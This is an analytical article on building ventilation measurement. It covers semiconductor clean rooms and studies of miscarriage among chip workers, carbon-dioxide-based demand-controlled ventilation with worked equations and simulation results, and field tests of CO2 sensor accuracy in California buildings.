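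The stated purpose of the current standard, ASHRAE's *Standard 62.1-2022*, is to provide air that is acceptable to occupants and "minimizes adverse health effects", which it says include sick building syndrome. The 2022 edition made no notable change to the ventilation rates, but it changed one word of the title, from "Ventilation *for* Acceptable Indoor Air Quality" to "Ventilation *and* Acceptable Indoor Air Quality". *ASHRAE (finally) Clarifies Ventilation Standard 62 IS NOT an Indoor Air Quality* (2022), by the ventilation company Build Equinox, quotes the committee's chair as saying the new wording recognizes that many other factors affect the air. In 2023, ASHRAE issued a separate document, Standard 241, on airborne infection, which Army doctors had linked to tight buildings in 1988. According to PHCPPros' trade magazine article *IAQ in built environments*, ASHRAE's earlier indoor-air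 standards had no requirements for controlling infectious particles in ordinary buildings.

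## Measuring for the product: air in chip clean rooms

Operators of semiconductor factories know far more about their air than the office managers of the 1970s did, because a speck of dust on a silicon wafer can ruin the chips on it. They do the most delicate work in clean rooms, where instruments count the particles in the air. Yet in the 1980s, women who worked in these rooms appeared to miscarry more often than other women at the same companies. The particle counts may well have been accurate, but they measured whether the air was clean enough for wafers, not whether it was safe for workers.

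### How a clean room works

Companies make chips in a fabrication room, or fab. Workers or machines there coat each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid dissolved in solvent. They project a pattern onto the coating, wash part of it away with developer, and etch the exposed areas with acid. They repeat these steps many times.

An international standard grades clean rooms by the number of particles in each cubic metre of air. ASHRAE's *Clean Spaces* gives the formula:

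maximum particles per m³ = 10^N × (0.1 ÷ D)^2.08

N is the class of the room, and the limit applies to particles of D micrometres or larger. A Class 5 room may have up to about 3,520 particles of half a micrometre or larger per cubic metre of air, and each step down in class number cuts the limit tenfold. Most newer semiconductor clean rooms in the United States are Class 5 or cleaner.

Fans keep the particle count low by pushing air through filters that remove at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. Most of the air then goes back through the filters, since it is already nearly clean and at the right temperature. ASHRAE (2021) gives a range of 15 to 600 air changes an hour, mainly of recirculated air. Particle counters give the controls feedback, as a thermometer does for heating.

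In this system, people count mainly as a source of dirt. ASHRAE warns that workers without proper gowns may be the largest source of particles inside the room, shedding up to several million a minute. Clean-room coveralls keep workers' skin flakes and hair off the wafers, but they are not designed to keep solvent away from the workers.

### Why the filters let solvent through

A particle filter is a mat of fine fibres that catches small particles when they touch a fibre and stick. Molecules of solvent vapour also touch the fibres, but most come off again and travel on with the air. To measure solvents in the air that chip workers breathed, Woskie, Hammond and colleagues had to trap the vapour in activated charcoal (*Personal Fluoride and Solvent Exposures, and Their Determinants, in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, 2000).

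With a steady source of particles, their level in the room settles at roughly

particle level = particles released per hour ÷ air filtered per hour

Solvent vapour behaves like the pollution in an office, so only outdoor air dilutes it.

Hesperian Health Guides, a publisher of health manuals for workers, says almost 70% of the air goes back into the clean room. In a room with 100 air changes an hour, about 30 would then bring in outdoor air to dilute the vapour. If an operator doubled the filtered airflow without adding outdoor air, the particle count would halve but the vapour concentration would stay the same.

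A clean room that recirculates its air can still get plenty of outdoor air. Thirty changes of outdoor air an hour is about fifty times the rate for a typical office at ASHRAE's current minimum. But chip clean rooms, unlike most offices, have open baths of acid and solvent, and recirculation can carry vapour from one bench to people working at another.

Engineers can also measure vapours, and a companion standard grades clean rooms by the chemicals in their air. ASHRAE again justifies this by the needs of the product, since chemical cleanliness is critical to many organic-based processes. Adding a sensor does not by itself protect workers. Whom the measurement serves depends on why people chose its target, because the level of solvent that spoils a wafer does not indicate the level that endangers a pregnancy.

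### The miscarriage studies

In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment paid for a health study of its chip workers, which Harris Pastides and colleagues published in 1988. According to *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995), the study's main finding was that miscarriages ended 35.3% of pregnancies among women in production and 17.8% among the others. The production group had only 34 pregnancies, of which 12 ended in miscarriage, compared with about 6 expected at the other women's rate. Schenker and colleagues also questioned whether the two groups were comparable, how well the researchers had verified the miscarriages, and whether women in production remembered theirs more fully.

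The industry's trade association then funded a much larger study, led from the University of California, Davis, and set up an independent panel of scientists to advise on it. It took three years and cost $3.8 million, according to UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*. The researchers approached the question in two ways:

- **Past pregnancies.** They interviewed 904 women at 14 companies who had been pregnant between 1986 and 1989, and checked reported miscarriages against medical records. After adjustment for age, smoking and other factors, fab workers had 1.43 times the risk of the other women. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.95 to 2.09.
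- **New pregnancies.** They followed about 400 women who gave daily urine samples, which revealed even pregnancies the women had not noticed. This removed the problem of memory, but only 53 women conceived. The adjusted ratio was 1.25, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.76.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University did a similar pair of studies at two IBM plants, and Correa and colleagues published the findings on solvents in 1996. Schenker and colleagues report ratios of 1.4 for 1,174 past pregnancies and 1.3 for 92 new conceptions. Both intervals again included 1, the ratio that would mean no difference. Also, only 25% of former employees took part in the IBM interviews, so the result could be wrong in either direction if women who had miscarried were more willing to talk or had been more likely to leave.

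The evidence is stronger for particular chemicals than for fab work in general. Many photoresists of the time contained ethylene-based glycol ethers, solvents that pass easily through skin. In the Davis study, women with higher exposure to photoresist chemicals had about 2.2 times the miscarriage risk of women who worked outside the fab. Of the 33 women with the highest exposures, 10 miscarried. At IBM the ratio was 2.3 for high potential exposure to glycol ethers and 1.3 for lower exposure. Glycol ethers also kill fetuses in several animal species. In 1983 a US government bulletin had reported this effect at exposures below the legal workplace limit, so the hazard was at least partly known by the time of the Davis pregnancies.

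Schenker and colleagues concluded that glycol ethers probably caused miscarriages, which seems fair. But the women exposed to glycol ethers also tended to use n-butyl acetate and xylene, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of any one solvent. They also found a higher risk among women exposed to fluoride in an etching acid, but their smaller follow-up did not confirm this.

Fab workers who described their work as extremely stressful miscarried more often, even after the researchers accounted for chemical exposure. Women who have miscarried may remember a job as more stressful than it was. But the stress could plausibly be connected to the product too, since the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) notes that carrying wafers by hand could put mental stress on workers as the wafers became more valuable.

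*Employment in electronics manufacturing and risk of spontaneous abortion* found no excess. Women in electronics production had 0.94 times the odds of miscarriage of other women, but the study included few chip workers. *Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2019) pooled six studies covering 1980 to 1993 and calculated a ratio of 1.29 for fab work, with an interval from 1.05 to 1.57. The ratio was 1.43 in the four cohort studies and 0.86 in the two case-control studies. For glycol ethers the pooled ratio was 1.43, but the studies disagreed so much that this result could be due to chance.

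### After glycol ethers

Chip makers responded by changing the chemicals. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry’s Environment, Health, and Safety Practices* (2024) lists ethylene-based glycol ethers among the substances the industry has eliminated. Propylene-based glycol ethers, which some photoresists already contained, are generally less toxic to reproduction in animals. The Davis researchers found no rise in miscarriages with increasing exposure to them.

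It is less clear what happened outside the United States. Kim, Kim and Lim (2015), in *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry*, could not establish whether Korean factories still used the older solvents. They examined health-insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 for women at Korea's three largest microelectronics companies. These women received treatment for miscarriage 13–67% more often than women of similar age in three comparison groups. Bank employees are probably the best comparison, since they also have stressful jobs but do not handle chemicals. Based on the paper's case counts, the chip companies' rate was 13% higher than the banks' for women in their twenties and 37% higher for women in their thirties. (The paper's list of ratios swaps these two figures.) The claims data did not show how many women were pregnant, so a company could have had a higher rate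 because more women there conceived. The data also did not separate fab workers from office staff, which could have hidden a larger effect among fab workers.

*The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) surveyed women at two Korean plants about 4,037 pregnancies and found no clear excess of miscarriages among fab workers. But for pregnancies up to 2008, women in packaging, where workers seal finished chips in resin, had 2.2 times the odds of miscarriage that clerical workers had. The gap disappeared for pregnancies from 2009 on. The researchers suggest that automation and newer processes reduced exposure.

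Their figures give that explanation little support:

| Pregnancies ending in miscarriage | Up to 2008 | From 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging workers | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| Clerical workers | 5.8% | 14.6% |

The gap closed because the clerical rate rose. The earlier clerical figure rests on only 8 miscarriages, and women may have forgotten or left out some that happened long before the 2015 survey. The early excess may therefore have been a fluke, and the later figures are poor evidence that packaging became safer.

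The trade association cites this study as reassurance about pregnancies after 2009 but leaves out the earlier result for packaging. It also argues that the exceptional chemical control needed to build chips with nanometre-scale features protects workers too. Modern tools are enclosed, automated and ventilated. An industry guideline written to protect workers requires chemical levels around a tool to stay below 1% of the occupational limit in normal use and below 25% during failures and maintenance.

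This is a good argument about enclosed tools, since a sealed chamber keeps dust away from the wafer and solvent away from the worker. It does not apply to particle filters, which help only the wafer when the pollutant is a vapour. The association also reports that over 98% of some 60,000 historical air measurements were below the strictest occupational limits of the time. But air measurements were also low in the Davis study. Schenker and colleagues thought that skin contact, for example while cleaning up spills, probably mattered more than breathing. Hallock, Hammond and colleagues (1993) studied short peaks in clean-room solvent levels, which a whole-shift average can hide.

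How safe a worker's air looks also depends on the limit used. The highest reading Woskie and colleagues took for one glycol ether was 4 mg/m³. That was under 1% of the US legal limit of 540 mg/m³, but 15% of the 27 mg/m³ limit that an association of industrial hygienists recommended.

The cancer evidence is also divided. The trade association cites a 2010 study it commissioned of more than 100,000 American chip workers, which found no increase in cancer deaths. *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers* reports that female operators died of leukaemia at 2.9 times the rate of the general population. Neither result shows what recirculated air contributed.

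Research since then has added little about pregnancies in today's fabs. *Parents' employment and non-chromosomal congenital anomalies in Korea* (2025) compares birth defects across broad industries, so it cannot isolate the effect of clean-room work. In 2019 Kim, Sung and colleagues called for a careful cohort study of current working conditions, but nobody appears to have published one by late 2026.

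### Ventilation or direct handling?

If the Davis ratio of 1.43 is causal, fab work caused about 30% of the miscarriages among fab workers. The best evidence on how much of this came from the shared air comes from 196 women who worked in fabs without exposure to photoresist chemicals or the etching acid. They breathed air from the same kind of system, and their risk of miscarriage was 0.98 times that of women outside the fab. Schenker and colleagues therefore blamed particular exposures in the fab and "not the room environment per se". But the group probably had only about 20 miscarriages, so by a rough estimate the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6.

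There is some direct evidence that ventilation affected exposure. Woskie and colleagues, whose work the industry also funded, fitted a model to xylene measurements from 27 workers:

ln(xylene in mg/m³) = −3.03 + 0.03 × (% xylene in photoresist) − 0.01 × (% outdoor air) + 0.01 × (wafer cassettes handled)

Raising the share of outdoor air by 40 percentage points would cut workers' solvent exposure by about a third. Using a photoresist with 40 points less xylene would cut it by about 70%. Handling 40 more cassettes would raise it by about half. A manager who sped up production would therefore also have exposed workers to more solvent, and the particle counters would not have detected it.

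The result for outdoor air is uncertain. Rooms with a larger share of it tended to have less airflow overall, and Woskie and colleagues suggest that xylene may have evaporated more slowly there. If so, the strong airflow that kept the wafers clean would have added to the vapour. Among the 16 workers who used a glycol ether, the share of outdoor air had no visible relation to exposure.

Korean sources describe the problem of shared air more plainly but do not measure its effect on health. Kim, Kwon and colleagues write that factories controlled general ventilation by particle count and that air mixed between processes, so fumes from hot packaging resin could reach people doing other work. In *Health Status, Health-Related Factors and Work Environment in Korean Semiconductor Workers*, current and former workers described open layouts where people could be exposed to substances they did not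 handle.

Ventilation designed to control particles was therefore probably a minor cause of the miscarriages, and possibly not a cause at all. Much more of the harm, if it was real, came from the choice of solvents and from having workers pour and wipe them up by hand. Companies made those choices to produce chips, but they did not need the most toxic solvents to make good chips, since the industry stopped using those solvents and its chips kept improving.

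## Measuring a stand-in: carbon dioxide and air quality

Many schools, offices and theatres control their fresh air by measuring the carbon dioxide people breathe out. As a room fills, carbon dioxide builds up and the ventilation system brings in more outdoor air. Engineers call this demand-controlled ventilation. Carbon dioxide is a decent guide to how many people are in a room. Operators often treat it as a guide to air quality too, but air quality also depends on what the furniture gives off and whether anyone present has influenza.

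### From the sensor to the damper

Without such controls, a ventilation system usually supplies enough outdoor air for the number of people the designer planned for, even when most of them are absent. In an amendment to its ventilation standard, ASHRAE (2023) set out how demand control should work:

1. A sensor 3 to 6 feet above the floor measures carbon dioxide in parts per million (ppm).
2. The controller subtracts the outdoor level, which the designer may either measure or assume to be 400 ppm.
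3. It compares the difference with a maximum for that type of room, such as 600 ppm for an office or classroom and 1,500 for a conference room.
4. It opens the damper in proportion. When the room is at the outdoor level, the damper admits only a minimum of fresh air. At the maximum, it admits the full design supply.

When people leave, the carbon dioxide reading falls, the damper closes and the building has less outdoor air to heat or cool. ASHRAE wrote these rules partly because its energy standard already required demand control in densely occupied rooms but gave no details on how to do it.

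### The carbon dioxide balance

The method rests on one equation for the carbon dioxide in a room:

V dC/dt = G + Q(C_out − C)

V is the volume of the room, C the share of carbon dioxide in its air and C_out the share outdoors. People add carbon dioxide at the rate G, and outdoor air flows in at the rate Q, pushing out the same amount of room air. Once the level stops changing, the left side is zero, and

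C − C_out = G ÷ Q

Emmerich and Persily (2001), in *State-of-the-Art Review of CO2 Demand Controlled Ventilation Technology and Application*, put the output of an adult doing office work at about 0.005 L/s. If each person gets 7.5 L/s of outdoor air, the level settles at

0.005 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 0.00067, or 670 ppm above outdoors

The number of people cancels out of the calculation, so a controller that holds the room at 670 ppm of carbon dioxide above the outdoor level gives each person 7.5 L/s of outdoor air, whether there are four people or thirty. The familiar ceiling of 1,000 ppm comes from almost the same calculation. In the smell experiments behind the 1989 ventilation rate, about 7 L/s per person satisfied 80% of visitors. That airflow corresponds to about 700 ppm above the outdoor level, which was then about 350 ppm.

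The sum assumes that people give off carbon dioxide at a known rate, that the air is well mixed, that the outdoor level is known, and that attendance and airflow stay steady for hours. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns that many real buildings do not meet these conditions. Nobody seems to have counted how many, but the assumption of a steady level must fail often, because the level approaches its final value slowly:

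C − C_out = (G ÷ Q) × (1 − e^(−Qt/V))

Carbon dioxide in an occupied room takes about three times V ÷ Q (the room's volume divided by its outdoor airflow rate) to get 95% of the way to a steady level. *Review and Extension of CO2-Based Methods to Determine Ventilation Rates* describes a classroom where outdoor air replaced about half the room's volume each hour, so getting that close would have taken nearly six hours. The children were never there for more than two and a half hours without a break. Carbon dioxide reached 2,100 ppm and had still not levelled off.

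Carbon dioxide also builds up slowly in large rooms with small audiences. FMJ's *Rethinking Demand-controlled Ventilation* gives the example of a 150-seat cinema with 50 people in it. The carbon dioxide level passes 1,000 ppm after 35 minutes but keeps rising for about five more hours. Darryl DeAngelis, who wrote the article and chairs the ventilation subcommittee for ASHRAE's standard, prefers ticket sales and direct airflow measurements to carbon dioxide readings. He also works for EBTRON, which sells airflow-measuring equipment.

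ASHRAE's committee has a good reply about the delay. People give off body odour roughly in step with carbon dioxide, so when the reading is low early in a film, the air does not yet smell. The committee says explicitly that odour is what it is "trying to control". This does not address pollutants already in the room when the audience arrived.

Differences in how much carbon dioxide people exhale can also make the reading misleading. Emmerich and Persily give an emission rate of 0.0029 L/s for a small child at a desk. When indoor carbon dioxide is 670 ppm above the outdoor level, such a child gets only about 4.3 L/s of fresh air, while an adult who walks around enough to double the usual output gets 15 L/s.

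Rising carbon dioxide outdoors might seem to be another way for people to end up short of air, but it works in the opposite direction. If the controller holds the room at a fixed 1,000 ppm, then

outdoor air per person = 0.005 ÷ (0.001 − C_out)

With outdoor air at 350 ppm, the system has to supply 7.7 L/s to hold the indoor level. At today's outdoor level of about 425 ppm, it has to supply 8.7 L/s, or 13% more, because the incoming air carries more carbon dioxide. The occupants lose nothing, and the owner pays a little more for energy. Many commercial sensors don't show even this effect, because they recalibrate themselves by treating outdoor air as 400 ppm whatever its true level.

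### Four people in a room for thirty

Suppose an engineer designs a room for 30 people at 7.5 L/s each, a total of 225 L/s. One afternoon only four people use it. A controller that holds carbon dioxide exactly on target cuts the supply to 30 L/s. Each person still gets 7.5 L/s, and the sensor shows the same 670 ppm above outdoors as it would in a full room.

The carpet and furniture meanwhile give off vapour at a constant rate E, however many people are there. Its level settles at E ÷ Q, so

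(E ÷ 30) ÷ (E ÷ 225) = 7.5

The four people breathe 7.5 times as much furniture vapour as a full class would, even though every part of the system is working as intended. Emmerich and Persily write that the level of such pollutants "may be high, low or in between" whatever the carbon dioxide reading.

The four people breathe 7.5 times as much vapour as they would have with the damper left open. That is a better comparison than with a full room, where thirty people at the original level would take in the same total amount as these four. If harm is proportional to exposure, the total harm is no worse than in the full room.

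Real controllers usually cut the air less than this, because they open the damper in proportion to the carbon dioxide instead of holding one exact level. With few people the level settles below the maximum, at a point where the damper is partly open. If the minimum supply is zero, the result is

Q = 225 × √(4 ÷ 30) ≈ 82 L/s

and the vapour is 2.7 times higher instead of 7.5.

The more direct remedy is to supply some air for the room itself, as the floor-area part of ASHRAE's current formula does:

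outdoor air = (rate per person × people) + (rate per m² × floor area)

Under the rate table that ASHRAE (2025) last amended in September 2025, a classroom for children over eight needs 5 L/s per person plus 0.6 L/s per square metre. A conference room needs 2.5 L/s per person plus 0.3 L/s per square metre, the same as an office. At the table's default density, a classroom for 30 people has an area of about 86 square metres. Its floor-area component is therefore about 52 L/s, and the controller may not reduce ventilation below that while anyone is using the room.

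| Controls with four people in the room | Outdoor air (L/s) | Furniture vapour |
|---|---|---|
| Full design supply left running | 225 | 1 |
| Carbon dioxide held exactly at 670 ppm above outdoors | 30 | 7.5 |
| Air in proportion to carbon dioxide, no minimum | 82 | 2.7 |
| Current classroom rates, people counted exactly | 72 | 3.1 |
| Current classroom rates, air in proportion to carbon dioxide | 101 | 2.2 |

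The area component protects people less in rooms designed for dense occupancy. In an office with 20 square metres per person, it makes up about 70% of the design supply, so demand control can remove at most about 30%. In a conference room with 2 square metres per person, it makes up about 20%, so a controller can cut most of the air when only a few people attend.

Controls can also supply too little air between the minimum and the maximum. ASHRAE (2024) notes that the logic in its control guideline, modelled on California's code, did not increase the airflow until carbon dioxide came within 200 ppm of the limit. In the classroom above, with a limit of 1,000 ppm and only the area component running, four adults would bring the level to about 790 ppm. That is below the 800 ppm at which such a controller would respond, so the supply would stay at 52 L/s, although the formula calls for 72. The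 2023 rules require the airflow to increase as soon as carbon dioxide rises above the outdoor level.

### Six simulated rooms

The arithmetic so far applies to rooms where concentrations have levelled off. But people come and go, and vapour from furniture builds up overnight while the fans are off. Persily, Musser and colleagues (2003) modelled these changes for the US standards institute NIST in *Simulations of Indoor Air Quality and Ventilation Impacts of Demand Controlled Ventilation*. They simulated a week in an office, a conference room, a lecture hall, two classrooms and the playroom of a fast-food restaurant. Furnishings in each room gave off a generic vapour at a fixed rate per square metre when the room was occupied, and at half that rate when it was empty. The researchers compared seven ventilation strategies and estimated the heating and cooling each would need in six American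 cities.

Overall, control by carbon dioxide raised the average carbon dioxide level by only about 100 ppm. The researchers summarize the increase in vapour as two- to threefold, which is fair for most of the rooms but not for the conference room:

| Conference room | Average carbon dioxide (ppm) | Average vapour (mg/m³) | Peak vapour (mg/m³) | Ventilation energy in Minneapolis (MJ/m² a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
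| Constant supply | 576 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 727 |
| Carbon dioxide control, no minimum | 691 | 0.22 | 1.06 | 233 |
| Carbon dioxide control, 25% minimum | 657 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 320 |
| Carbon dioxide control, area minimum and lower design rate | 1,090 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 71 |

With no minimum ventilation, the average vapour level rose about sevenfold and the peak 35-fold, while carbon dioxide rose by a fifth. Exposure was worst early in the day, because vapour had built up overnight and the first people to arrive were too few to raise the carbon dioxide enough to start the ventilation. With a constant air supply, the fans had cleared the room before anyone came in.

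Always supplying at least a quarter of the design airflow prevented about four fifths of the increase in average vapour levels. This minimum reduced the ventilation energy savings in Minneapolis from 68% to 56%. Flushing the room before people arrive might also help, but the researchers did not simulate it.

The area component did less well. In the last row of the table, the minimum is only 30 L/s, compared with 118 L/s for the 25% minimum, so a minimum expressed in the right units can still be too low. The row uses rates that ASHRAE was then considering, and ASHRAE's current table has the same rates for conference rooms. These rates also cut the full design supply by more than two thirds, so part of the extra vapour would have been there without demand control.

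None of this shows that anyone would fall ill. The simulated conference room had so much air to begin with that a sevenfold increase in vapour only brought it to 0.22 mg/m³, the average in the simulated office under constant ventilation. The emission rates came from limited field data, and the researchers deliberately assumed that little air leaks in overnight, which raises the morning peaks.

Persily and colleagues also argue that carbon dioxide control was acceptable because it did about as well as a perfect system that matched the air supply to the exact number of people, which the standard of the time allowed. Their argument shows that the method complied with the standard. It is poor evidence that the standard was good enough, because the perfect system also let vapour build up in the conference room, to an average of 0.30 mg/m³.

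### People and infectious people

A carbon dioxide sensor responds the same way to a healthy person and to one with influenza. If one of the four people in the large room is infectious, the other three breathe up to 7.5 times as much virus as they would with the damper open. The true ratio is smaller because some of the virus is filtered out, settles or dies.

A group of four is less likely than a group of thirty to include an infectious person. This roughly offsets the reduced ventilation, so each person's average risk over many meetings is about the same as in a full room. But leaving the damper open would make the risk in small meetings much lower. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several organizations recommended switching demand control off or lowering its setpoints, according to ASHRAE's position document on indoor carbon dioxide (2025).

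Air-cleaning devices can make carbon dioxide readings overstate or understate the risk of infection. A good particle filter removes virus but leaves the carbon dioxide, so the air may be safer than the reading indicates. A device that removes only carbon dioxide lowers the reading without removing virus, and the controller would then close the damper even when the room is full of people. ASHRAE's rules forbid using carbon dioxide to control ventilation in rooms with such devices.

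They also forbid it in health-care rooms because "an unknown number of infectious individuals may be present". That reason is sound, but it applies to many other places. The same table allows the method in the sleeping areas of barracks, with carbon dioxide up to 900 ppm above the outdoor level, although the best evidence that a tight building spreads disease comes from Army barracks.

### The case for demand control

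Constant ventilation at the design rate wastes a lot of energy in rooms that are often half empty. In the NIST simulations, demand control cut the energy needed to heat and cool outdoor air by 10–80%, and by roughly 20% in the office, where attendance was steady. *Effect of sensor position on the performance of CO2-based demand controlled ventilation* (Pei, Rim and colleagues, 2019) cites measured savings at a university library of 22% of heating and cooling energy and 40% of fan energy.

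Controlling ventilation by carbon dioxide can also give people more outdoor air than they had before. A damper with a fixed minimum opening doesn't adjust when a meeting fills up, and as PNNL warned, the opening may admit much less air than the operator believes. A carbon dioxide controller would open it further. Many crowded rooms have no mechanical ventilation. Honan, Gallagher and colleagues reviewed measurements from 2,444 classrooms in *Indoor Air Quality in Naturally Ventilated Primary Schools* and found a median carbon dioxide level of 1,487 ppm, with 81% of the rooms above 1,000 ppm. *A ventilation intervention study in classrooms to improve indoor air quality* reports that installing mechanical ventilation controlled by carbon dioxide lowered the levels significantly. More outdoor air also dilutes furniture vapour and viruses, so in such rooms these pollutants fall along with the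 carbon dioxide that stands in for them.

This benefit is limited because ASHRAE does not require a system to supply more than its design rate. If 45 people crowd into the room designed for 30, each gets 5 L/s, and carbon dioxide climbs to 1,000 ppm above the outdoor level even with the damper fully open. The high reading still gives the operator a reason to open a window.

Controlling ventilation by carbon dioxide therefore helps most in a crowded room with too little air and does the most harm in a nearly empty room with new furniture. A generous minimum ventilation rate keeps much of the energy saving in both cases, and there seems to be no good reason to run without one while people are in the room.

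### Does a reading under 1,000 ppm mean good air?

The 1989 edition of ASHRAE's ventilation standard limited indoor carbon dioxide to 1,000 ppm. ASHRAE later removed the limit because people misinterpreted it, but many still believe it is required. A worked example stayed in an appendix for much longer. The Government of Alberta explains that the example produced a setpoint of 700 ppm for an open office, and that people applied this figure to every kind of room until ASHRAE deleted the appendix.

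ASHRAE's current position is that carbon dioxide does not indicate overall air quality, though it can help people check ventilation if they understand its limitations. ASHRAE's *Indoor Carbon Dioxide, Ventilation and Indoor Air Quality* (2026) adds that a reading far above the expected range probably means the ventilation is not working properly, but a low reading does not guarantee good air. The ventilation standard now lists carbon dioxide setpoints for demand control, with a note against using them to judge air quality. The note seems unlikely to prevent that use, because the table of limits appears in a standard called "Ventilation and Acceptable Indoor Air Quality".

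All of this assumes that carbon dioxide itself is harmless at ordinary indoor levels. Satish, Mendell and colleagues (2012) challenged that assumption in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*. They put 22 people in an office-like chamber for three sessions of two and a half hours each, and added pure carbon dioxide to the air in two of the sessions. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's summary, scores on six of nine measures of decision-making were 12–23% lower at 1,000 ppm than at 600 ppm. At 2,500 ppm, scores on seven of the nine were 44–94% lower. A later experiment with 24 people found similar drops on the same test.

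Other experiments have not found this. *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition* describes a trial in which 22 astronaut-like volunteers took the same test at four carbon dioxide levels. They did worse at 1,200 ppm than at 600, but at 2,500 and 5,000 ppm they mostly did as well as at 600 or better. This is strange because a toxic gas should do more harm at higher levels. *Cognition, Economic Decision-Making, and Physiological Response to Indoor Carbon Dioxide* (2024) reports no significant effect on 20 people who spent eight hours at 3,000 ppm and eight at 900. Of the ten experiments with pure carbon dioxide that the Berkeley laboratory reviewed, five found some loss of performance, mainly on demanding, stressful tests, and five found none.

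ASHRAE calls the evidence inconsistent and says it does not justify changing the standards, but it also cites experiments in which mice that breathed 2,000–4,000 ppm of carbon dioxide developed inflammation. Submarine crews work at several thousand ppm, so the very large effects in the 2012 study are hard to believe, but a small effect on difficult tasks remains possible.

If carbon dioxide does impair decision-making, the effect would matter most in conference rooms. ASHRAE calculates that the carbon dioxide level in a full conference room with the minimum ventilation its standard allows would settle above 2,500 ppm, the level at which Satish and colleagues found the worst decisions.

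## Measuring wrongly without noticing: sensors and classrooms

Adjusting ventilation by carbon dioxide level works only if the sensor is accurate, and many installed sensors are not. The controller usually has nothing to check the sensor against, so if the sensor reads low, the room gets too little outdoor air while the manager's screen shows a normal level. Many California classrooms have also had too little outdoor air without the staff noticing, often because of a closed damper or a badly set fan.

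### 208 sensors in 34 buildings

California's building code required manufacturers to certify that a sensor for demand-controlled ventilation would stay within 75 ppm of the true level for five years. In *Demand Controlled Ventilation and Classroom Ventilation*, Fisk, Mendell and colleagues (2012) tested the accuracy of 208 installed sensors in 34 commercial buildings, chosen without regard to building age or sensor type. They checked 90 of the sensors fully, by feeding them gas at five known concentrations. They compared the rest with an accurate instrument placed beside each sensor.

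At 1,010 ppm, 40% of the 90 sensors were off by more than 75 ppm, 19% by more than 200 and 13% by more than 300. Older sensors were not consistently worse than newer ones. Among sensors that their makers described as self-recalibrating, 14% were off by more than 100 ppm, compared with 54% of the others.

The researchers then gave managers new sensors in exchange for nine that had large errors, and tested the old ones in the laboratory. Four of the nine gave almost the same output however much carbon dioxide was in the air, which shows that a useless sensor can stay in service. The share of all sensors that fail this way may be much lower, because the researchers picked these nine for their errors.

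None of the managers reported recalibrating a sensor since its installation, and some did not know the level at which their system was supposed to add air. This was partly excusable, because some manufacturers advertised sensors that never needed calibration under normal conditions. Fisk, Sullivan and Faulkner (2010), in *Recommended Changes to Specifications for Demand Controlled Ventilation in California’s Title 24*, add that many sensors had no port for test gas or came without calibration instructions.

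Even an accurate sensor can give misleading readings if it is in the wrong place. In some of the meeting rooms that Fisk and colleagues measured, carbon dioxide concentrations differed by more than 200 ppm between points on the walls, perhaps because people were breathing out near some of those points.

### What a low reading does to the air

Suppose a controller holds a room at 1,000 ppm, the outdoor air is at 425 ppm, and the sensor reads 200 ppm low. The controller is satisfied when the reading is 1,000, but the true level is then 1,200. If each adult gives off 0.005 L/s of carbon dioxide, the balance between what people breathe out and what fresh air carries away gives the supply per person:

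- accurate sensor: 0.005 ÷ (0.001000 − 0.000425) ≈ 8.7 L/s
- sensor 200 ppm low: 0.005 ÷ (0.001200 − 0.000425) ≈ 6.5 L/s
- sensor 200 ppm high: 0.005 ÷ (0.000800 − 0.000425) ≈ 13.3 L/s

With the sensor that reads low, people get a quarter less air than the designer intended. If the errors above 200 ppm in the California survey split evenly between high and low, about one sensor in ten would have reduced people's air by at least this much.

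Some sensors read high and others low. At 1,010 ppm, the average reading was only 9 ppm below the true value, although the typical error, ignoring its direction, was 138 ppm. But high and low readings do not cancel out in the air supply. In the example, the sensor that reads high adds 4.6 L/s of outdoor air per person, while the one that reads low removes only 2.2 L/s. A building with one of each heats and cools more outdoor air than a building with two accurate sensors, yet people in the room with the low-reading sensor still get too little.

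A manager is also more likely to notice a sensor that reads high than one that reads low. A high reading brings in too much outdoor air, which raises the energy bill, and in very hot or cold weather the equipment may struggle to hold the temperature, so people complain. A low reading brings in too little outdoor air, which lowers the bill. The temperature and the carbon dioxide reading both look normal, so nobody has a reason to connect a headache or a cold with a sensor. A manager looking for wasted energy will therefore tend to repair only the sensors that read high.

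This is an inference from how the system works, since nobody seems to have studied which faults managers catch. Even the wasteful fault may be hard to notice. Outdoor air has a modelled cost of roughly $1.50 to $4 per L/s a year in Albuquerque and Boston, so an extra 4.6 L/s for each of 30 people would add about $200 to $550 a year, which could easily go unnoticed in a large building's bill. If managers had been removing the sensors that read high, those still in service should have read low on average. They read only slightly low near the usual setpoints, and in the checks at around 500 ppm they read 60 ppm high on average. This is consistent with managers correcting neither kind of error.

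As a safeguard, California's code made systems go back to supplying the full required amount of outdoor air when they detected that a sensor had failed. This helps if a sensor stops sending a signal, but a sensor stuck at 700 ppm can go undetected because it sends the same signal as a working one in a half-empty room.

### Newer sensors and the rules for them

In 2010 Fisk, Sullivan and Faulkner asked California to require a port for test gas on every sensor, a calibration within 60 days of installation and a visible display. They did not think replacing old sensors would be enough, because new ones were also inaccurate. When the Iowa Energy Center tested 15 new models, errors above 200 ppm were not unusual and the largest approached 500 ppm.

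Sensors have improved since then. In *Measurement and Control of Ventilation Rates in Commercial Buildings in California*, Chan, Dutton and Fisk (2019) tested seven sensor models, using three sensors of each, for two years in an office, a conference room and a classroom. The average error, ignoring direction, was about 7%, compared with 14–16% in the earlier survey. In the office, four of the models were accurate to within 75 ppm more than 95% of the time. Another model was off by more than 75 ppm over half the time in all three rooms. The other six models tended to read slightly low, which would give people slightly too little fresh air.

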